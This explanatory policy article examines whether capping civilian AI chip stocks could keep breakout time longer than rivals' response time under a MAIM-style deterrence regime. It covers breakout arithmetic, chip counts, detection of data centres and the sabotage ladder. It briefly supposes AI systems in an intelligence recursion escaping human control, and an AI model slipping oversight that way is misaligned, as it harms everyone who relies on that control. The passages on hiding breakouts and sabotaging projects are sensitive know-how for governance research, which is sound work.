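# Capping civilian AI compute growth to preserve warning time under a deterrence regime

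## What is an AI deterrence regime, and why does civilian computing matter to it?

An AI deterrence regime is an arrangement in which states refrain from seeking dominance through artificial intelligence because they expect rivals to detect and stop the attempt. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which prepares training data. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War doctrine under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

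Under a regime of this kind, companies can go on building and selling AI models, and rivals threaten only a project that would give one state an advantage the others could not overcome. The threat works if rivals can detect such a project and respond before it succeeds. Civilian computing can shorten the time they have, because a government that decided to cheat could take over chips that already serve paying customers instead of building a secret machine from scratch. The more of those chips there are, the sooner it would finish.

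### What states fear and what they threaten

The fear concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state is in danger if a rival builds such a system, whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that keeps control can overpower everyone else, while losing control puts everyone at risk, including the rival's allies. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expand on the first danger in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop and field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Promises of peaceful use would not help much, since no rival could rely on them.

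It is still unclear how real the danger is, and Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about it in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House. The political scientist James Fearon argues there that even very advanced AI would not allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, because the task is enormously complex, nobody can rehearse it in the real world, and the defender can use decoys, randomise and keep systems off the network. Karl Mueller cautions in his chapter that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so the prospect of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if the strike is technically impossible. Mueller's point probably matters more than Fearon's for a deterrence regime, at least as long as governments take the prospect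 of such a strike seriously.

Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about a state achieving dominance through "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research and development in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. Critics have pointed out that the United States and China are only months apart in AI, which makes a decisive lead look unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state could scale up automated research so far that the gap would grow beyond months. They say, citing most projections, that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, while one of their critics, David Abecassis, has argued that it could take days to weeks. The timing matters because a rival could do far less about a project that takes a week than about one that takes a year.

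Against such a project, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that grow more visible and more violent:

1. Espionage. A rival's intelligence services find out what a project is doing and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work, for example by tampering with the training data so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Overt cyberattack. The rival disrupts the cooling of a data centre or the power plant that supplies it, and accepts that everyone will notice.
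4. Physical attack on the data centres.
5. Broader hostilities, in which the rival threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests. Under MAD, a state deters attack by being able to retaliate afterwards, while MAIM relies on sabotaging a rival's AI project before the rival has superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and add that the threat can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. MAIM depends on timing in a way that MAD does not, because a submarine can still retaliate after its country's cities are destroyed, but sabotage is probably worthless once a rival has superintelligence.

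Some critics doubt that the threat would deter at all. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues observe that a state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival wrecked it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that tries anyway, because the state has to spend heavily on protecting the project, and doing so reveals its intentions. This seems right, but it lowers the aim from preventing an attempt to slowing and exposing it. Others doubt that states could reliably observe each other's progress, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) sets out.

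### Why the regime has to spare commercial AI

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use inspections and other transparency measures so that nobody disables a data centre that only runs consumer services, partly because doing so would damage the ordinary economy. A regime that treated every large data centre as a target would also have few willing members, because governments want this industry. In September 2026, Donald Trump stood outside the White House with the heads of the largest AI companies and repeated his support for rapid construction of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). And a state that expected attacks on its commercial AI whatever it did would have no reason to hold back.

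Commercial and forbidden AI projects run on the same equipment. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in an arms-control "dead zone". Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and infrastructure that outsiders can observe, but civilian and military AI are deeply entangled and often functionally identical. An inspector would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe would prefer that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel that makes military AI visibly distinct, with separate hardware or verifiable watermarks.

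Intelligence recursion makes the overlap worse, because chips that answer customers' questions can be dangerous as well as chips that train new models. An automated research programme consists largely of many copies of a finished model reading, writing code and planning experiments at once, which is much the same work for the hardware as serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that their owner can set to a training mode or an inference mode, which would make it harder to use a customer-serving data centre for training. The modes would do less to stop a data centre from running automated AI researchers, although these would still need some chips in training mode to test their ideas.

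### The terms, with examples

Five terms describe the hardware and what it does.

- Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, or the amount of calculation someone does with them. A company that rents a thousand chips for a week is buying compute.
- A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers count the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, manages about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. If 100,000 of them ran at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, they would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.
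- An H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up different chips: it expresses any stock of them as the number of H100s with the same processing performance. Fifty thousand chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 make 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chip stock of a country or company is everything it holds, in this unit.
- Training produces or improves a model, and inference runs a finished one. A company that feeds a model billions of lines of code until it can program is training it. When a customer asks that model for a program, the answer takes inference.
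- A cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job. Twenty thousand chips in one building with fast links between them are a cluster. The same chips in two hundred towns, with ordinary internet connections, are not.

Breakout means using permitted civilian compute for a project that the regime forbids. Suppose a government orders its largest cloud company to drop its customers and run an automated AI research programme for the state. The company needs two months to clear the chips, connect them and install the software (conversion time), and then four months to run the calculation (run time). Breakout time, counted from the decision to the success of the project, is six months.

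A rival could pick up the first sign, perhaps the customers' complaints, one month after the decision. That leaves a warning time of five months. Response time is the time the rival needs to detect the breakout, be sure of it, decide and act. If this takes three months, the rival has two months to spare and the threat is believable. If the chip stock then grows until the calculation takes two months instead of four, warning time drops to three months and the margin is gone, though nobody has broken any rule and the rival is no slower than before.

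The idea is to limit how much civilian compute exists, or how its owners group it, so that breakout time stays longer than response time. Strictly, warning time has to exceed response time, since part of a breakout may pass before any outsider could see it, but a longer breakout will usually give a longer warning. The limit could apply to a country's whole chip stock, the size of any one cluster, or the capacity that companies keep for inference.

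### Capping compute and capping capability

A limit on compute is different from a limit on AI models' capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a proposal to limit capabilities, which they call the "moratorium strategy" and contrast with MAIM. Under this proposal, governments would halt development once tests showed that a model had hazardous capabilities, such as skill at hacking.

A compute cap would let a company train and sell the most capable model it could within its allowance of chips. A capability cap would instead ban models that passed a specified test, with no limit on how many chips a company owned. It therefore wouldn't limit how quickly a state could build a banned model once it chose to violate the cap. If a state complied for years while its chip stock grew tenfold and then broke the cap, it would have all of that hardware ready to use, and its rivals might have very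 little time to respond.

A compute cap has the opposite weakness. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less compute, continues under the cap. A stock of chips that would first have needed a year for a forbidden project might later need only six months. A fixed number of chips therefore does not guarantee a fixed breakout time, and a cap that at first left ample warning could later leave too little, even if no one cheats.

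Hendrycks and Khoja tie MAIM's own red line to an activity rather than to either of these. They think disruption is clearly warranted when a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state is engineering the next generation of AI on its own. A compute cap would not move that line. It would be meant to ensure that a state that crossed the line could not finish the work before other states reacted.

### How things stand in late 2026

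As of early December 2026, no country has capped civilian compute to preserve warning time. MAIM itself is a proposal, and no treaty establishes it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that its minimal form doesn't need a treaty, because states already routinely spy on each other's AI and prepare cyberattacks. That may be true, but without a treaty, rivals have no agreement on what is forbidden and no right to inspect anything.

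In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, according to the two governments' statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has reported an agreement on the number of chips. The accord that Trump and the AI companies signed in September is voluntary, and the commitments that The Straits Times reported cover independent audits, internal controls and unintended hacking.

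Some limits on compute are legally binding, but they exist for other reasons. American export controls restrict which chips China can buy, and Bessent described the aim as keeping the American lead. He said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one Chinese buyers could get under licence, and that they had ordered few. In the same week the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Because these controls slow the growth of only China's chip stock, under a deterrence regime they may lengthen the time China needs for a breakout but do not slow an American one.

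The nearest thing to a physical cap in the United States is New York's moratorium. In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul stopped permits for new large data centres for up to a year to protect the environment and the power grid (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). The order applies to projects that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). If an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 50 megawatts can power about 35,000 of them, so the threshold works a little like a limit on cluster size. The moratorium's effect on the national chip stock must be small, because developers can build elsewhere and the largest data centres were not going to New York anyway. Fourteen state legislatures have taken up bills to restrict data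 centres, but most of the restrictions in force are municipal. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

A national moratorium is only a proposal. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, has introduced an Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, and that the Republican senator Josh Hawley called for a moratorium after his party's losses in the November elections. Leading and incoming House Democrats joined the call on 17 November, according to News From The States' *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, remains firmly opposed, according to Patteson and Merino (2026), in *Daily on Energy*. The public argument is mostly about electricity bills, land, water and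 noise. If Congress passed a moratorium for those reasons, it would still slow the growth of the American chip stock, but it would bind only one country and could end as soon as utilities could meet demand.

International schemes aimed at compute itself are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places them at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. They include a "Global Compute Pause Button" with FLOP limits and chip registries, and an agreement on secure chips that borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. All of them rely on technology that is not yet ready for enforcement, such as on-chip meters that record how much computation a chip has done.

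The claim that growing compute shortens the time available for enforcement currently rests on theoretical models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development during which chips keep accumulating. In every variant where the parties have any time to react at the start, they have less two years later.

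## How does the stock of civilian chips set the length of a breakout?

Breakout time is the sum of conversion time and run time, and the number of chips directly affects only run time. Suppose the forbidden project takes C FLOP. The state diverts N chips, each with a top speed of p FLOP per second, and achieves a share u of that speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Together they perform N × p × u FLOP every second, so

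breakout time = conversion time + C / (N × p × u)

Doubling N halves run time and leaves conversion time unchanged. In practice, conversion might take longer because the state would have to remove more customers and connect more machines.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Let C be 10^28 FLOP, about twenty times the largest training run with a public estimate. Let p be 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of one H100, let u be 0.4, and assume conversion takes 60 days. One million H100-equivalents then perform 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second and take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or 289 days, to reach C.

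| H100-equivalents diverted | Run time | Conversion time | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 289 days | 60 days | 349 days |
| 10 million | 29 days | 60 days | 89 days |
| 100 million | 3 days | 60 days | 63 days |

A cap that held the stock at one million chips instead of ten million would give rivals almost nine more months. Holding it at ten million instead of a hundred million would give them less than four more weeks. Run time and conversion time are equal at about 4.8 million chips. Above that number, conversion takes up most of the breakout, and a cap does not affect how long conversion takes. A state worried about a rival with a large stock would probably do better to slow conversion, for example through controls in the hardware.

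A difference of four weeks could still decide whether a rival responds in time. A rival that noticed the breakout on the first day and needed 75 days to respond would be in time if there were ten million civilian chips, but too late if there were a hundred million. However, the cap helps only if the response time falls between 63 and 89 days, which makes it a fragile basis for a treaty.

The result also depends heavily on C. If the project took 10^30 FLOP, even a hundred million chips would need 289 days, so a cap at that level would preserve a lot of time. If it took 10^27, one million chips would finish in 29 days, and it would have been too late years ago for a cap to gain much. Anyone setting a cap has to guess C and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

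The 60-day figure is also a guess, but some commercial experience bears on it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus 1 data centre in just over four months. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to bring delivered hardware into service in spring 2025, and weeks by the end of that year. Converting chips that already run in a data centre skips most of this work. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, so a large data centre can change users by contract. Sixty days may therefore be longer than needed for chips that already run large models, but too short if the state had to link hardware from hundreds of buildings into one cluster.

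### How many chips there are and who has them

Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports, finds that global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). Its *Trends in AI* gives a rate of 2.5 times a year for newly sold capacity since 2024. Epoch fits both rates to the capacity sold each quarter, not to the total stock. They differ mainly because the longer period includes 2023, when new capacity grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and Nvidia's H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch found no statistically significant sign of it and thinks a lull between chip generations could explain the data.

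The stock limits N. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Only 12 to 16 million of these were probably in operation, because installation takes months. The stock tripled during 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. A stock can grow faster than sales for a while after a surge because it was so small before. Tripling to 20 million means that about 13 million of those chips were less than a year old.

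If 2026 sales were 2.5 times those of 2025, they would add about 33 million and bring the total to about 53 million. This fits Jason Li's November 2026 finding of 2.6-fold growth in one year, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace the world would pass 100 million in autumn 2027, slightly earlier than the December 2027 date that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025.

No state could divert the whole world's chips. Since 2022, about 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to the same Epoch AI overview. If the world stock of 53 million H100-equivalents were split the same way, the United States would have about 38 million and China about 5 million. If each country diverted everything, the example's run would take 8 days in the United States and 55 in China, and the whole breakout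 would take 68 and 115 days. With seven times as many chips, the United States would finish less than twice as fast. A cap at current levels could preserve at most 8 days of American run time but up to 55 days of Chinese run time, which is an awkward starting point for a treaty meant to reassure both sides.

Most of these chips do not belong to the companies that build the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for what the five best-supplied laboratories used in December 2025:

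- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT: 1.7 million H100-equivalents
- Google DeepMind: 1.6 million
- Anthropic: 1.2 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1.0 million
- SpaceXAI, the successor of xAI: 0.6 million

Their total of about 6 million was probably less than half of what was operating worldwide. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but they use much of it to serve cloud customers or to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Smaller language model developers and companies working on images, biology and robotics use some of the rest.

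So a limit that applied only to the leading laboratories would leave more than half of the chips uncapped, and a government planning a breakout could requisition those. That share may shrink, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples, which gives them about 80 percent within five years. Such concentration would probably make conversion faster even if the total stock stopped growing, because a laboratory's chips already run large models and its staff know how to train them.

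### The largest runs and a pooled national project

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs have probably taken place since, but companies disclose little about their newest models. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a commercial run would reach the example's 10^28 FLOP less than two years after Grok 4.

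Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At u = 0.4, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in ten days and complete the example's run in 193 days on its own. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would cut the 193 days to 78. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

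Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out if it pooled private compute in one project and paid for it on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. NASA at its Apollo peak took about 0.8 percent of American GDP, which would now be $244 billion a year. Three years of such spending would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Extrapolating Nvidia's sales instead gave 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Their final estimate was 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run known when they wrote.

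The breakout formula gives nearly the same answer from their inputs. Running 27 million chips for 100 days at u = 0.4 comes to 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP if the chips use an 8-bit number format, which doubles the example's speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Their chip count now looks low, since the American stock has probably passed 27 million a year early. Their electricity estimate of 7.4 gigawatts also looks low. Colossus 2 draws about 950 megawatts according to Epoch AI, and at its ratio of power to chips, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 17 gigawatts, though newer chips will need less. Power would be a serious obstacle to putting the whole project on one new site, but much less of one for a government that took over existing data centres, which already have power.

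A cap would still make a difference if a project really needed 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The project would run for 100 days on 27 million chips and 27 days on 100 million, so holding the stock at 27 million would preserve more than two months of warning time.

### Better methods shorten the run on a frozen stock

So far C has been fixed, but algorithmic progress lowers it every year. If C falls threefold a year, a run that takes a frozen stock of a million chips 289 days at first would take 96 days a year later and 32 days a year after that. To hold run time steady, the cap would have to make owners switch off two thirds of their chips every year. It is hard to imagine any government agreeing to this. The alternative is to combine the cap with limits on research into better methods, which would be difficult to check because ideas spread easily and many experiments are small.

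A freeze would still help. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year and C falls threefold, run time shrinks 7.5-fold in a year. A stock of ten million chips that first needed 29 days would need only 4 after a year of growth, but 10 under a freeze, a gain of six days. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause in development that has the opposite gap, because it lets chips pile up. The cap would also have to count H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that performance per chip in the leading systems grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so owners could stay under a limit on the number of chips and still gain compute by replacing old ones.

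Threefold a year is a reasonable reading of recent estimates of efficiency gains, but some are much higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, pools four estimates. One is based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it finds a gain of 3.2 times a year (90 percent interval 1.5 to 6.8). *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about 3 by the same method. Another of the four covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6.

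Anson Ho, one of the two people behind the national-project estimate, thinks progress is faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), his best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between twofold and fiftyfold. He includes training done after a model's first long run, such as training it to reason, which the published estimates do not fully capture. He acknowledges that the evidence is weak. One critic has argued that the rates in one of his papers could be up to nine times too high because the paper treats every laboratory's methods as equally good.

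The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. It measures how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. A developer who is catching up can sometimes save a great deal of compute by training on a better model's answers. A state building something new cannot do this, so 60× per year is probably too high for a bid for superintelligence. It may be about right for a state that wants to match a rival's forbidden project.

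These differences strongly affect how long a cap can preserve warning time. The run time on a frozen stock of chips falls by 90% in a little over three years at twofold a year, two years at threefold, one year at tenfold, and seven months at fiftyfold. A treaty that takes two years to negotiate could be out of date before it enters into force.

A cap might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured efficiency gain comes from very few changes, mainly the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which current language models use. It also finds that the gain grows with scale. In its experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If much progress works like this, developers under a cap would miss the gains that appear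 only in larger runs.

The evidence for this is thin, since the experiments stop at about 10^18 FLOP and the results for modern models extrapolate over five orders of magnitude. A breakout would also pool chips into a training run far larger than any under the cap, and might realize the postponed gains all at once. Ho says that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is probably the reason.

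### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the final training run, but developers run many experiments first. Most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other laboratories. If experiments took twice as much compute as the final run, the example's 29 days on ten million chips would become 87. Some of this work also has to happen in sequence, because researchers need the result of one test before they can design the next. Berg and Ho say of their own estimate that a jump of several hundredfold in scale would need trial runs at intermediate sizes, and that more chips would not remove the wait.

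A careful government could do much of this beforehand. Experiments on better training methods look like ordinary commercial research, so a regime that tolerates commercial AI would tolerate them. The state would then break the rules only for the final run. The formula therefore underestimates how long a breakout from nothing would take, and is more accurate for one that a state has prepared for years.

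Very short run times are also unrealistic. A hundred million chips could finish the example's run in three days only if they all worked on one job at nearly full efficiency, but they would be spread across many sites with slow links between them. The run might actually take weeks, and adding chips would shorten it less than the formula implies. For slow breakouts, the formula overestimates the time because new chips keep arriving. A state that started with one million chips and increased its stock 2.5-fold a year would finish in about 217 days instead of 289.

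The most serious omission is a breakout that needs no new training run, because the state uses copies of an existing model for AI research. Conversion could then be very quick. Companies already use models for research on a growing scale. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of the coding-agent work that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month.

Such a project has no fixed C. Its length depends on how much faster research goes with more copies, and ten times as many copies would probably not make research ten times as fast. Phil Trammell argued in July 2026, in a report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining the work of millions of automated researchers could limit progress. Suppose, for illustration, that research speed grows with the square root of the number of chips, and that a project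 would take 90 days on ten million chips. It would take 28 days on a hundred million and 285 on one million. Holding the stock at ten million instead of a hundred million would then preserve 62 days, more than twice as much as in the training example. So a cap could preserve more time against automated research than against a training run, if the research takes months to begin with.

That condition may not hold, because automated researchers would look for ways to do more with the same chips, and each success would speed up the rest of the project. Ho reports that some estimates of this feedback are high enough for progress to keep accelerating without more hardware, while others are too low.

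FLOP are also a poor measure of how many AI researchers a stock of chips can run, because memory and the links between chips matter too. In Li's November 2026 comparison, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Under a cap in H100-equivalents, owners could run more agents by replacing old chips with new ones of the same nominal speed.

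## How much warning do detection and response need?

A deterrence regime depends on how breakout time, which the breakout formula estimates, compares with response time. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of response time for AI. Researchers have studied how well a rival could find data centres and count chips, but they rarely estimate how many days this would take, and they have written far less about how long governments would then take to respond. The best evidence comes from Iran, where a 2015 agreement capped a civilian industry to increase warning time.

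### Noticing a sign

Large data centres are easy to recognise in satellite images because few other buildings of their size have so much cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate relies on a single open test, in which software recognised every data centre above that size and missed the few below it. A breakout on a million chips would use far larger sites. But rivals already know where those sites are, and a government takeover would not immediately change how a data centre looks from above.

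Electricity use may reveal more. Customers' demand rises and falls over the day, while a long training run draws power steadily, so a sudden switch to steady use could be a sign that training has begun. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it would be difficult to tell from power consumption what chips are doing if a state wanted to hide it (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). A rival would also need the cooperation of the utilities that hold the readings.

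Chip accounting starts from sales. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20 million chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave around a million unexplained. This accounting puts an upper limit on the possible size of a hidden cluster, but it would not reveal that a known owner had put its chips to a different use.

Inspectors inside the building could find out more. Scher and Thiergart say that, if governments allowed it, inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Checking what the chips calculate is harder. An operator could log every job, and inspectors could rerun some jobs to test the log, but they would need a computing centre that both states trusted not to leak the code. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most verification methods, including those built into chips, need years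 of research before they can be used.

People may be the quickest source of warning. Taking over many commercial data centres would cut off customers and involve many engineers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of claim. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to learn what the laboratories are doing.

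This access is uneven. Jason Ross Arnold, who wrote the observability critique for AI Frontiers, argues that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. The United States might therefore need more warning time than China. Intelligence services can also miss developments that nobody has tried hard to hide. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost much less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

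### Working out what the sign means

Arnold gives the example of American intelligence learning that China is stockpiling advanced chips. China could be starting a bid for superintelligence or preparing a nationwide cloud service. If Washington mistakes a cloud service for a bid for superintelligence, it sabotages an ordinary business and may start a conflict, but if it makes the opposite mistake, it may have no later chance to act.

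Governments had a similar problem with nuclear tests. In 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete test ban would have needed inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on the science. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

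If the suspected state doesn't cooperate, certainty can take years. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, began finding traces of uranium at undeclared Iranian sites in 2019. The agency reported Iran to the Security Council for not cooperating in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *UN Watchdog Says Iran Is Not Cooperating With Investigation Into Uranium Traces* (2026). A state that feared a rival's superintelligence would not wait that long, so it would have to act on weaker evidence.

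### Deciding and acting

No one seems to have estimated how long a government would take to decide on a response. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond to it, which would probably save time. But a government could also decide too quickly. Arnold points out that a government that fears permanent defeat may prefer attacking now to waiting for better information, so short warning time could lead to an attack on a false alarm as easily as to no response at all.

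A cyberattack could be fast if the attacker had prepared it, but one attack may not be enough. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have. Developers who discover sabotage in a training run can go back to the last good copy of the model. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China commonly slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but he had yet to see it stop one.

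If sabotage only delays a project, the rival has to repeat it or use more violent means, so warning time has to cover several attempts. Hendrycks and Khoja point to the fragile supply chain for AI chips, which a powerful state could block for months or years. Blocking it would do little against a breakout that uses chips already in place.

A rival could instead respond by racing, in which case the size of its own compute stock matters. In the earlier example, where each country diverts all its compute, the breakout takes 68 days in the United States and 115 in China. The United States could therefore start 47 days after China and finish at the same time, while China would lose even if it started on the same day as the United States. China would have to rely on sabotage, and would have 68 days to detect the US breakout and complete its attacks.

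In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These figures are one analyst's judgement, but they suggest that a long warning time would be far from sufficient for deterrence.

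### The dispute over red lines

The time a rival has to respond also depends on what triggers the response. Hendrycks and Khoja's red line is fully autonomous AI research. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could draw it. The same AI systems that write commercial software could soon be doing the forbidden research, so a rival would need to monitor very closely and react almost at once. He also considers the proposal circular, because rivals need inspections to know whether someone has crossed the line, but they are supposed to obtain those inspections by threatening to attack whoever crosses it.

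Delaney adds that a state could advance in small steps, with slightly more chips and slightly larger runs each time, so that no single step would justify an attack. A nuclear strike, by contrast, is a distinct event. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford likewise thinks AI deterrence lacks the clear red line of nuclear deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted MAIM. They also deny that a red line must be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. A state can also use early, mild sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far. If a red line at autonomous research turns out to be too late, they say, the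 same transparency measures could support earlier lines that leave more margin.

The reply about races in general is a fair defence of MAIM, but it doesn't give anyone more time. Ambiguity may deter a cautious government, but it may also slow the government making the threat, because its officials must first agree that the rival has gone too far. The point about earlier lines is more useful. Abecassis similarly would move the line back to chip manufacturing or to the concentration of compute in data centres, and accept that this delays some of AI's benefits. A compute cap could serve as such a line. If a state had to exceed the cap before it could attempt a breakout, the violation would give rivals a countable sign months before the forbidden project began. Rivals would get no such sign if the state could break out with the chips the cap allowed.

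### Warning as a bargain of its own

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, asks whether states could agree on warning without agreeing on limits. In his example, the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute, and an undeclared run of that size is a violation. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat compares them with chip inventories and can ask for access. Daley considers this bargain weaker than a cap on capabilities but less demanding, since both countries can continue to develop AI without having to stop at a given level.

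Daley thinks the bargain is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead would last. If a large enough lead were permanent, the leader would gain from surprise and have no reason to give it up. This is a serious limitation, because Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence for exactly the case where a lead could be decisive. Two governments might still accept the bargain if they were unsure who would win.

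Daley worries most that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Records that show a run stayed below the threshold can also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its chips, or how often a laboratory runs experiments. Each side therefore limits what it hands over. This leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand more access. AI tools that are better at spotting violations can also extract more secrets from the same records.

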